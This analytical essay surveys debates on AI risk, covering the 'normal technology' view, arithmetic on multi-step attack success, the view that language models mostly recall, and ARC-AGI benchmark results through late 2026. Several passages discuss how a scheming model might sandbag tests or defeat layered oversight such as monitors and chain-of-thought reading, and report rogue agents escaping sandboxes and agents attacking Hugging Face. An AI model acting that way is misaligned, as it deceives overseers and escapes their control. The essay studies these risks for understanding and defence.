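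Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI learns more slowly where its mistakes can harm people. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar cycle, in which better driving allows more time on the road and so produces better data. But this took more than two decades, because a mistake can kill someone and developers could make each round of practice only somewhat larger than the last. Gaining new knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires experiments that involve people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale these up quickly.

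Narayanan and Kapoor want to explain danger in terms of "power" instead of "intelligence", and they define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably become more capable without limit, but they deny that capability has to turn into power, since people decide which systems get money, machinery and access to important decisions. In their account, people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they concentrate on techniques for stopping a powerful one from acting against human interests. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, also defend the role of institutions, and complain that writers on AGI treat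 it as a universal solvent that will dissolve those institutions.

The most direct reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The reply disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals.

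The most damaging point, though, comes from Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, who write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal with a new model doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. So the history of electric motors is weak evidence about misuse, although it is good evidence about jobs and economic growth. The physical steps of an attack are the remaining obstacle. A biological attack still takes materials, specialised equipment and know-how that nobody has written down, while an attack on software may need none of them.

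The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that much of it is secret and that it needs a separate analysis. This is a large exception, because armed forces have money, materials and laboratories, and in wartime they accept risks that a car company would not. For example, the scientists who built a bomb within seven years of the discovery of fission worked for a government at war.

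### From gradual ability to gradual risk

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a joint statement by the two camps. The *AI 2027* side also expects progress to be continuous, but to speed up sharply around the time AI automates AI research. So people can agree that AI's abilities will grow without sudden jumps and still disagree about whether anyone will have time to react.

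A slow, steady rise in ability can produce a sudden rise in risk. Suppose a harmful plan has ten new steps, all of which must work. If a system succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, the whole plan succeeds with probability p¹⁰. That is 0.1% when p is 50%, 35% when p is 90%, and 90% when p is 99%. If the system improved from 50% to 70% per step, the plan's chance of success would rise by less than three percentage points, and an observer might reasonably conclude that the plan was hopeless. But a further improvement from 70% to 90% would raise the chance of success by another 32 points.

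Real attackers can correct mistakes. If the system detects that a step has failed and can try once more, each step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)² instead of p, which can make the whole plan much more likely to succeed.

| Success rate of one attempt at a step | Ten-step plan, one attempt per step | Ten-step plan, up to two attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 39% |
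| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 90% makes the plan 357 times as likely to succeed if the system gets one attempt at each step, and about 16 times as likely if it gets two. With a second attempt, the plan's chances rise less steeply but start rising at a lower success rate per step. With ten attempts per step, a system that fails half the time completes the plan 99% of the time. Most of the rise then comes between 10% and 30% per step, where the plan's chances go from 1.4% to 75%. The failure rate on single steps is therefore a badly misleading measure of the danger.

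Fallback plans help less when ability is low. If an attacker has three independent ten-step plans and a 50% chance of completing each step, the chance that at least one plan works is 0.3%. With a 90% chance of completing each step, it rises to 72%.

All of this assumes that the system can tell when it has failed, that it can readily try again, and that the next attempt isn't likely to fail for the same reason. Software often meets the first two conditions. In a laboratory, each failure can use up weeks and scarce materials, and a suspicious order may bring the police. If the system lacks an idea that a step requires, trying ten times may be no better than trying once.

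A good argument for gradual risk is that there are many possible attacks of different lengths. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a two-step attack works 81% of the time, a ten-step attack 35% and a fifty-step attack 0.5%. Short attacks should therefore become common well before long ones do, and total harm should rise more smoothly than the success rate of any single plan. People would also get a warning, but how much time it gave them would depend on how fast the systems were improving, because at 99% per step the fifty-step attack works 61% of the time.

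### What defenders can do with the time

Defenders can use the same arithmetic. If they make every step of a ten-step plan slightly harder, so that an attacker's success rate per step falls from 99% to 90%, the plan's chance of success falls from 90% to 35%. They can also make one step so hard that it works only 5% of the time, which limits the whole plan's chance to 5% at most. They don't need to know the whole plan to do this, so they have some protection even against a method nobody has thought of, provided it still needs a material or a permission that someone guards.

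This is the best case for what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience, the capacity to deal with harm wherever it comes from. For phishing, resilience means email filters, safer browsers and trained staff. For biology, their 2026 essay recommends better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and having trusted experts look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI.

They prefer this to nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can have powerful models, for instance through licences or a ban on open-weight models (models whose trained weights anyone can download). They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and the methods for building AI are well known, so restrictions would delay the spread of powerful models only briefly unless governments kept tightening them. Restrictions would also leave more of the world dependent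 on a few models, and a flaw in one of those would affect everything built on it. Toner also prefers resilience, although she takes the danger of catastrophic misuse seriously.

Defenders have coped with superhuman tools before. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Although anyone could download them, they became mainly defensive tools because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that attackers gained a large advantage for a time in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

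In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the economics writer Derek Thompson (2026) accepts their account of jobs but not of safety. As they summarise him, he thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because dangers emerge that even its developers didn't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation. They answer that such regulation is costly and hard to end, and that it wouldn't hold for long anyway.

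That answer doesn't address a problem in their position. If organisations adopt new technology slowly, defenders will too, because most defenders are organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with too little protection, and their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), notes that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, and a hospital is in danger from then until it installs the fix. Slower adoption makes that period longer.

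*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) offers moderate hope from history because societies usually adapt to the risks of new technology, though mostly through deliberate effort, as when speed limits helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain. Narayanan and Kapoor call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming and blame a system in which too many people can block a decision. They don't claim that the effort is under way on the scale required.

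The same weakness appears in the argument over what happened to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, some people saw the beginnings of a machine civilisation. According to Venkatesh Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, security sceptics saw an ordinary failure involving poor isolation, exposed passwords and agents with too many permissions. The sceptical reading fits the view that risk grows by degrees, since people already knew how to prevent all of those faults. But it isn't very comforting, because one of the world's leading AI companies had not prevented them.

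### What would count against it

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough in AI's abilities should not by itself make readers more sceptical of their view, because the view concerns AI's effects on society and allows for rapid technical progress. They make one exception in a footnote, saying they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it repeatedly designs better versions of itself. They also expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong about the view as a whole.

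Narayanan and Kapoor have made some predictions that could be proved wrong. In their 2025 essay, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They discount experiments in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway, so a fair test of persuasion would have to ask for something the subject had good reason to refuse. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

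By May 2026 he and Kapoor had already partly revised their view of what AI agents can do. Google had claimed that a team of agents built an operating system for $916.92. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. But they objected that the agents may have relied on memorised patterns, since students often build toy operating systems and publish the code, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Memorisation would be a less plausible explanation if agents built a kind of software nobody had written before and outsiders could check the full records.

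Evidence about harm would matter more than any of these. If attackers kept a large advantage in software for years after defenders had the same models, the comparison with fuzzers would fail. The hope of a warning would also fail if a serious attack used a method that nobody had seen in a milder form.

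## The view that today's models mostly recall, and that this protects people for now

A third group accepts that broad knowledge and strong novel reasoning would be dangerous together, but thinks today's language models have only the knowledge. On this view, models do well on so many questions because their training covered something similar, and they do much worse when it didn't. People would be fairly safe from dangerous discoveries by AI until someone builds a system that reasons better. The group disagrees about how long that will take, and several members expect the change to be sudden.

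### Knowledge that looks like reasoning

*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, a 2026 post about large language models (LLMs) on the forum LessWrong, makes the case in Cattell's terms. Its author used to think that a model with human-level scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, would be a general intelligence. Models now do very well on the SAT but are still mediocre at many other tasks. The author explains this by arguing that training builds crystallized intelligence much better than fluid intelligence. If so, a model that equals a person on familiar work would be far weaker than that person on unfamiliar work.

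The post rejects the idea that models merely parrot their training text. It treats crystallized and fluid intelligence as two ends of a scale, which runs from rules of thumb that work only in one narrow situation to an understanding of the world general enough to produce new tools and concepts for a new problem. A footnote compares today's models to "a horde of precocious 12-year olds, each with a different hyperfixation".

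The author then sets out what the post calls the "hungry for domain data" hypothesis, which makes three claims:

1. AI companies are running out of human-written text to train on. (The post cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that this will happen between 2026 and 2032.)
2. Further training will need synthetic data, which computers generate, or far more data from particular fields, and companies can't easily get either for every field.
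3. Models won't generalize very well, so a shortage of data in a field will hold back their performance there.

If the hypothesis is right, AI will improve fastest where data is cheap to collect. In programming, mathematics and digital games, a computer can produce new problems and check the answers. Companies can collect data about ordinary business from products already in use. Medicine is harder because so many things in a living body affect each other, and learning about them would take a great many experiments. The shortage of data therefore protects people only until a company decides that those experiments are worth the money. The author thinks such an investment might make advanced molecular design by AI possible, and expects the results to be destabilizing.

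The author sees only about a 20% chance that all this will seriously slow AI compared with the median forecasts of the AI Futures Project. One reason for doubt is that models have become much better at chess since 2023, especially since reasoning models arrived, even though the amount of chess in the training text probably hasn't changed much. Their answers also improve when they think for longer, whereas a model that only applied simple rules of thumb would stop improving after a few words.

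A commenter on the post agrees that models rely mostly on crystallized intelligence, but adds that training on varied tasks may also teach them habits for exploring a problem and adjusting to what they find. This makes the view harder to defend, because if those habits let a model solve problems with no close precedent, it has fluid intelligence in the sense that matters for risk, even though the habits came from training.

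### Why weak reasoning would make deception harder

The post calls weak fluid intelligence "great news for alignment risk" while it lasts. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A scheming system hides that it has other goals by behaving well while someone is watching. The author thinks successful scheming may require very good general reasoning, because the system would have to get past several kinds of oversight at once. Developers can regularly test its abilities, examine its internal workings for signs of deception, have specialised AI systems monitor it, and secure the computers it runs on.

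To sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, a scheming model would have to realise that it was being tested, decide which answers to spoil, and make its failures look natural. If it did this reasoning in its chain of thought, an overseer might read the plan. The author thinks a model could hardly hide the plan from every layer of oversight unless it could do all the reasoning in a single pass through the network.

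Several layers of oversight also multiply each other's effect, provided that they fail independently. If three independent checks each catch half of all deceptions, only one deception in eight gets past all three. A system that reasoned well about the checks could look for a deception that defeats all of them together, and then the multiplication would no longer hold. A system that relied on recall would need luck or a similar example from its training. (It might find one, because people have written a great deal about deceiving guards, auditors and, more recently, the overseers of AI.)

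This protection does not cover every risk. The author thinks models are already superhuman in parts of cybersecurity, where data is plentiful. A model can also guide a novice through a known procedure by recall alone. And agents can do damage when their developers are careless. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that the AI researcher Yann LeCun blames recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. If he is right, those agents did not need to be brilliant to escape.

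### Inventing an explanation

*AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, an earlier essay, gives two reasons people expect language models to level off. Some have a theory of what powerful AI requires and think language models lack something it calls for. Others are unimpressed by what the models do and expect data or computing power to run out first. The LessWrong post relies mostly on observed performance and data. Three researchers have offered theories, and if they are right, the limit will last as long as developers keep to the same basic method.

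Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three kinds of inference. Someone who knows that rain makes the street wet and sees rain can deduce that the street is wet. Someone who sees rain and wet streets together on many days can infer the rule by induction. Someone who knows the rule and sees a wet street can guess that it rained, which Peirce called abduction. Abduction can also mean inventing a new rule to explain a surprise. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly getting better at deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that a new scientific theory needs.

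His example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity agreed with almost every measurement. Experimenters had found that an object's weight and its resistance to being pushed depend on the same mass, to within one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which scientists attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A program that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to learn from.

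Einstein began by imagining that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity on the way down. Conversely, a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects hit the floor just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, and he built general relativity on this equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks that a modern language model, given the principle and Einstein's other assumptions, could plausibly derive the theory, and might even find the mistaken assumption that delayed Einstein by two years. But he doesn't think it could come up with the principle, because Einstein got that from imagined physical experience and the model has only text. As a remedy, he proposes a world model, a learned simulation of physical surroundings in which an AI system could, for instance, cut an elevator's cable and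 see what happens.

Nearly every human scientist would fail the test of coming up with general relativity, and a discovery can be dangerous without being that original. Meitner and Frisch's explanation of fission was also abduction in Peirce's sense, but it used only ideas that physicists already had. A model could be capable of that kind of discovery even if it could not have come up with general relativity.

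Zahavy also says that Chollet's ARC puzzles require an abductive leap, because a solver has to infer a hidden rule from two to five examples. According to *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, models do well on ARC, which is hard to reconcile with a structural inability to make such leaps. Zahavy responds that ARC leaves out the physical imagination that Einstein relied on. But he limits his remedy to the physical sciences and accepts that mathematics and computer science may need a different kind of grounding. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect a lasting limit in software.

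### Judging new ideas

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying things and receiving rewards. In his 2026 talk *AI Creativity and Discovery*, he retells an old joke about a reviewer who finds a researcher's work both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. Sutton thinks this describes AI that learns only by imitating examples. In his view, its output is good where it follows the training data, because people or nature supplied the quality, and new where it departs from that data by chance.

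According to Sutton, discovery takes three steps: producing many different possibilities (variation), finding out which of them work (evaluation) and keeping the best (selective retention). Generative AI has variation, since chance affects each word it writes. But he says that imitation gives it no way to evaluate the results while it runs, so any valuable new idea it happens to produce is lost.

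A random choice among learned patterns can combine good parts in a way nobody has tried, and the result may be both new and good. The division into good output from data and new output from chance is therefore too simple. The argument about evaluation is stronger, and it matches the difficulty with the critic in Gwern's daydreaming program.

Sutton exempts some AI systems from his criticism. He credits AlphaGo, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code with finding things that are both novel and good. All three work in domains where a program can check the results. He also accepts that some language models now do more than imitate. This is a large exception, because his criticism applies to training by imitation alone, and leading developers now also train reasoning models by grading their answers.

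The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* notes that it is an open question how far evaluation can extend beyond games, code and other easily tested work. *A Bear Case*, a set of predictions from 2025, forecasts that reinforcement learning will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains where checking is easy, and that it won't set off runaway self-improvement in "soft" domains.

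A person can also do the evaluating. In Sutton's example, someone asks a program for many pictures and picks the best, so the person and program together form a system that discovers. A skilled chemist with a laboratory and bad intentions could likewise evaluate a model's suggestions for a poison. The lack of built-in evaluation therefore protects least against people who already have expertise and equipment.

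### Learning from text alone

LeCun, another Turing Award winner who now runs AMI Labs, a company that develops world models, thinks the limits of today's models start with what they learn from. Speaking in Paris in September 2026, he called language models very limited and said they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). In Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he says that people who feel they have an expert with a doctorate beside them actually have a system with a gigantic memory that is good at retrieval but doesn't invent new solutions.

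Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* sets out the calculation he uses to support this. A large model might train on 20 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which at about 3 bytes each makes 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 115 terabytes. The child has therefore taken in more data through the eyes alone than the model got from text, even though the model's text is more than anyone could read in a lifetime. The child's data was also about how the physical world behaves.

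The comparison shows that text leaves out a lot, but it doesn't show that the missing data is necessary for reasoning. Most of what a child sees at one moment is nearly the same as a moment earlier, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there was to learn. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data and still learn to solve unfamiliar problems, although, unlike a model trained on text, they can touch things and act on the world. A poor grasp of physical things would hinder a system much more in laboratory work than in an attack on software.

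LeCun's alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA system builds an internal representation of its surroundings and learns to predict how they will change, rather than predicting the next word. LeCun doesn't see the limits of language models as temporary protection against something worse. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried about extinction at all. Others do worry, because people like him are looking for a better method.

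### How the protection could end

The knowledge and computing power for a very capable AI system already exist. If only a better way of learning is missing, whoever finds it could use them right away. AI researchers call such unused resources an overhang. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* warns that a method that learns more from less data could have a "dramatic" overhang to draw on and make AI much more capable in one jump. The author expects even modest AI help with research to lead to such a method eventually, and probably soon.

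The most detailed version comes from Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute. According to Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes puts the probability of doom at 90%, although he expects language models to level off before they become truly dangerous. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is present in the human brain but missing from language models. The instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and humans invented farming, science and computers without any change to the brain's design.

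Byrnes thinks language models became useful early because they imitate human text, which quickly brings them close to what people already know but gives them no clear way to go beyond it. A brain-like system would have to work everything out from scratch, as AlphaZero did with Go, and would look unimpressive for a long time. But whatever let it reach human understanding would also let it go further with very little extra work.

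His estimates are extreme. He expects that once such a system does anything impressive, it will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to turn it into a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything. *AI 2027* estimates millions of person-years for the same step. In calendar time, he expects it to take at most two years and possibly almost no time. Training might need only one consumer graphics card. He guesses that all this is 5 to 25 years away. The system wouldn't need to start with the broad knowledge that today's models already have. It could acquire that knowledge by reading, taking a day to understand a new subject better than any human expert.

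Acquiring knowledge may take more engineering than this suggests. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) points out that JEPA has no permanent store of facts. It either compresses a fact into its weights, where changing it requires retraining, or holds it in a short-term memory that loses it when cleared. The paper adds that JEPA was never meant to solve this problem. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel summarises Sutton's position as the view that a new architecture will let systems learn continually on the job and make present language models obsolete. Such a system could keep what it read, but nobody has yet built one that does this reliably and reasons as well as a person.

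Byrnes presents his numbers as guesses and says he won't argue in the essay for his belief that language models will level off. A simple core also doesn't guarantee quick progress. The main idea of a language model fits in a few pages, but turning early versions into useful ones took years of work. Byrnes replies that he can't think of anything that would hold a brain-like system back after it became impressive.

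A reader of *Foom and Doom 1* drew the opposite conclusion, that if language models stop improving, there is no strong reason to expect anything much better within 5 or 10 years, because neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the brain's algorithm. The reader called this "a big sigh of relief". Someone replied that the computing power for the necessary experiments has only recently become cheap.

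*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tries to estimate the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. If the last big advance came t years ago, a simple form of the law puts the chance of another within the next s years at:

chance = s / (t + s)

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is nine years old. The chance of an equally large advance within nine years is then 9/18, or 50%, and within three years it is 3/12, or 25%. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. These figures depend heavily on the choice of past advance, and an equally large advance might not be the one that AI needs. They still give some reason to doubt that a new method must be many decades away.

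The essay also expects a smoother change than Byrnes does. It argues that companies will keep using language models until the models stop improving, then spend a few months trying alternatives they already know about. After that, progress would continue from the same point at the same rate. If so, people would lose the protection without a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

### Whether a delay would help

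One reader of *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* thinks weak fluid intelligence would delay powerful AI by a few years but worsen people's chances of surviving it. Much of today's safety research studies language models, expecting the findings to carry over to later systems. The reader cites Google DeepMind's safety team, whose approach assumes that general ability won't make large sudden jumps. If language models disappoint, companies will have a strong financial reason to look for a system that learns faster from less data. Developers might then find that their existing safety methods no longer work. For example, overseers couldn't read a chain of thought if the new system didn't write one.

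One reply is that a slower path gives people time. Another commenter agrees that the weakness is good for safety as long as it doesn't create an overhang. Byrnes would also prefer brain-like systems to arrive later, because he thinks far too little safety work is ready. But he wants that work to address these systems now, while they are obscure and harmless. He doubts that they could help with it later, because by the time they were good enough at safety research, it would be even easier to turn them into a superintelligence. He also thinks government monitoring of large data centres would help only a little if tens of thousands of groups could train such a system on ordinary hardware.

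The value of the extra time depends on how people use it. Resilience measures such as DNA screening don't depend on how an AI system learns, so they would still be useful if developers changed the learning method, but research into the inner workings of one kind of model might not be.

### What the view predicts

If models mostly recall, they should do better in fields with more training data and checkable answers, even when the problems are equally hard for people. They should also do badly when familiar habits mislead them. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* suggests testing this with a "trap" game, such as a variant of chess in which controlling the centre is a mistake. People often fall into traps too, so a fair comparison would give both time to learn the new rules. The post also suggests making a model forget a principle and checking whether it can work it out again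 from what it still knows, which a model that relied on recall should fail to do.

Discoveries are a less straightforward test. People who hold this view expect them mainly in mathematics and code, but people who fear the combination also expect them there first. If models mostly recall, discoveries should stay rare in fields such as medicine until companies collect much more data or find a new method, but they should spread to those fields without either if models already reason well.

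If this view is right, misbehaving systems will also mostly use known tricks, and AI will speed up research as an assistant long before it can replace a senior researcher. Supporters of the view could explain away almost any AI success by saying that something similar must have been in the training data. To avoid this, they would have to name in advance a problem that recall could not solve, and outsiders would need enough access to the training data to check for similar material.

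## Tests that separate reasoning from recall

If today's models mostly recall, they should do badly on problems unlike anything in their training. Some researchers test this with puzzles that need hardly any knowledge. Others keep the rules of a task the same and change only how familiar the problems are. Until the middle of 2026, both kinds of test suggested that models reasoned poorly about anything new. Then, within about six months, scores on the best-known puzzles rose from almost zero to almost perfect. The familiarity studies described below used older models, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

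### Puzzles that need almost no knowledge

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be that objects fall as if under gravity, or that everything except the largest shape disappears. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This takes only basic knowledge, such as that objects hold together when they move and that one shape can be inside another. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't help with the next.

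The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the series and gives its history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In a 2020 contest on the first set, ARC-AGI-1, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Training language models on more text helped very little. Base models still did poorly in March 2026, although a person needs only about 30 seconds per puzzle. Scores rose when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 arrived.

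A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Its puzzles take several steps of reasoning, and people need about five minutes for each. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored over 90% on both sets.

### When practice looks like reasoning

A high score means less if developers trained their model on thousands of similar puzzles. The foundation keeps the official test puzzles private, which should stop models from memorising the answers. But *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers can train a model for the test without seeing those puzzles. A developer has a model write new puzzles in the same style and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process. After millions of practice puzzles, few of the hidden ones would be unfamiliar to the model. The foundation believes that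 this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though perhaps not on purpose.

Its published example comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In its chain of thought, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC or the code. The model's training must have included a lot of ARC material. That isn't very surprising, since the public puzzles have been online for years, and it doesn't show that anyone trained the model on millions of imitations.

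There is better evidence that practice could produce a high score without general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that the company trained a model with 75 million weights only on ARC data. The model solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, and training and testing took little more than four hours on one graphics processor. Language models that score this well have billions of weights or more. The small model solved only about 17% of the puzzles on ARC-AGI-2, so practice alone helped much less with harder puzzles.

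In spring 2026 the foundation also made the broader claim that reasoning models can automate work in a field if they know enough about it and a program can tell exactly whether an answer is right. It concluded that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on the model's knowledge. If so, weak reasoning would offer the most protection where it matters most, because models would reason worst about things nobody has written about yet.

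The contrast with people is overstated, since people also reason better about what they know. The fields in which models succeed may just be the ones where companies have spent money so far, and success there doesn't show that models would fail at something unfamiliar. Testing that requires a task about which models have no stored knowledge, and the foundation had just built one.

### Games without instructions

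ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games. The board is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. A player has up to five keys and can also undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

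The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go", and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. A program that presses keys at random for a million steps should not be able to win any level after the first. To make practice less useful, the foundation published only 25 of the games and made the other 110 harder, with different mechanics. It uses 55 of these to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for a contest.

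The score measures how efficiently a player learns. For each level, *ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions the AI took, a, with a human baseline, h, which is roughly the median among people who finished that level on their first try:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25% for the level. If it took 100, it would score 1%, but the foundation stops the AI at five times the human baseline. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves.

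Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the AI has finished the first k, its score for the game is the smaller of two numbers:

E = min[ (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ]

Suppose an AI finishes three levels out of five and takes twice the human number of actions on each. The three levels carry 6/15 of the weight and each earns 25%, so the score for the game is 10%. If the AI had been faster than the baseline on all three, the first number would have limited it to 40%. The final result is the average over all games. (The foundation says a level can earn at most 115%, but the printed formula squares the 1.15, which gives 132%. The difference affects a game's score only when very efficient levels make up for inefficient ones.)

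The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. It excluded the other games. The average person scores much lower than 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible because players lose points for not finishing a game and for taking more actions than the median. Alberto's statement that humans reliably score over 90% is hard to reconcile with these rules.

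### From under 1% to almost 100%

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the private games, 0.50%. A model would score about that if it finished the first level of four of the 55 games as efficiently as a person, and nothing else. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.25% for the same model. The foundation was then comparing models with the second-best of ten players, a stricter standard than the one it adopted in April.) Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

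Models made little progress for a few months. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. Playing with the Standard harness is a little like losing your train of thought after every move and having only your notes to go on.

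OpenAI had complained about this in July. It found that the foundation's harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every turn, and that the harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if they are available to all customers and weren't developed for the benchmark, but he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

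The foundation had good reason to insist on that limit. In an early test, researchers at Duke University studied a few of the public games and then built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6. With the harness, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness contained its designers' ideas about certain games, and those ideas did not help with a game that worked differently.

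*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a short news report from December, gives results for newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on the Standard harness.

| Model | Results published | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spring 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
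| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same minimal setup. The Provider Adapter result is more useful for estimating what a model can do in actual use. OpenAI's own products use both of the settings it recommended, and anyone who wanted to do harm with a model would choose the setup that worked best.

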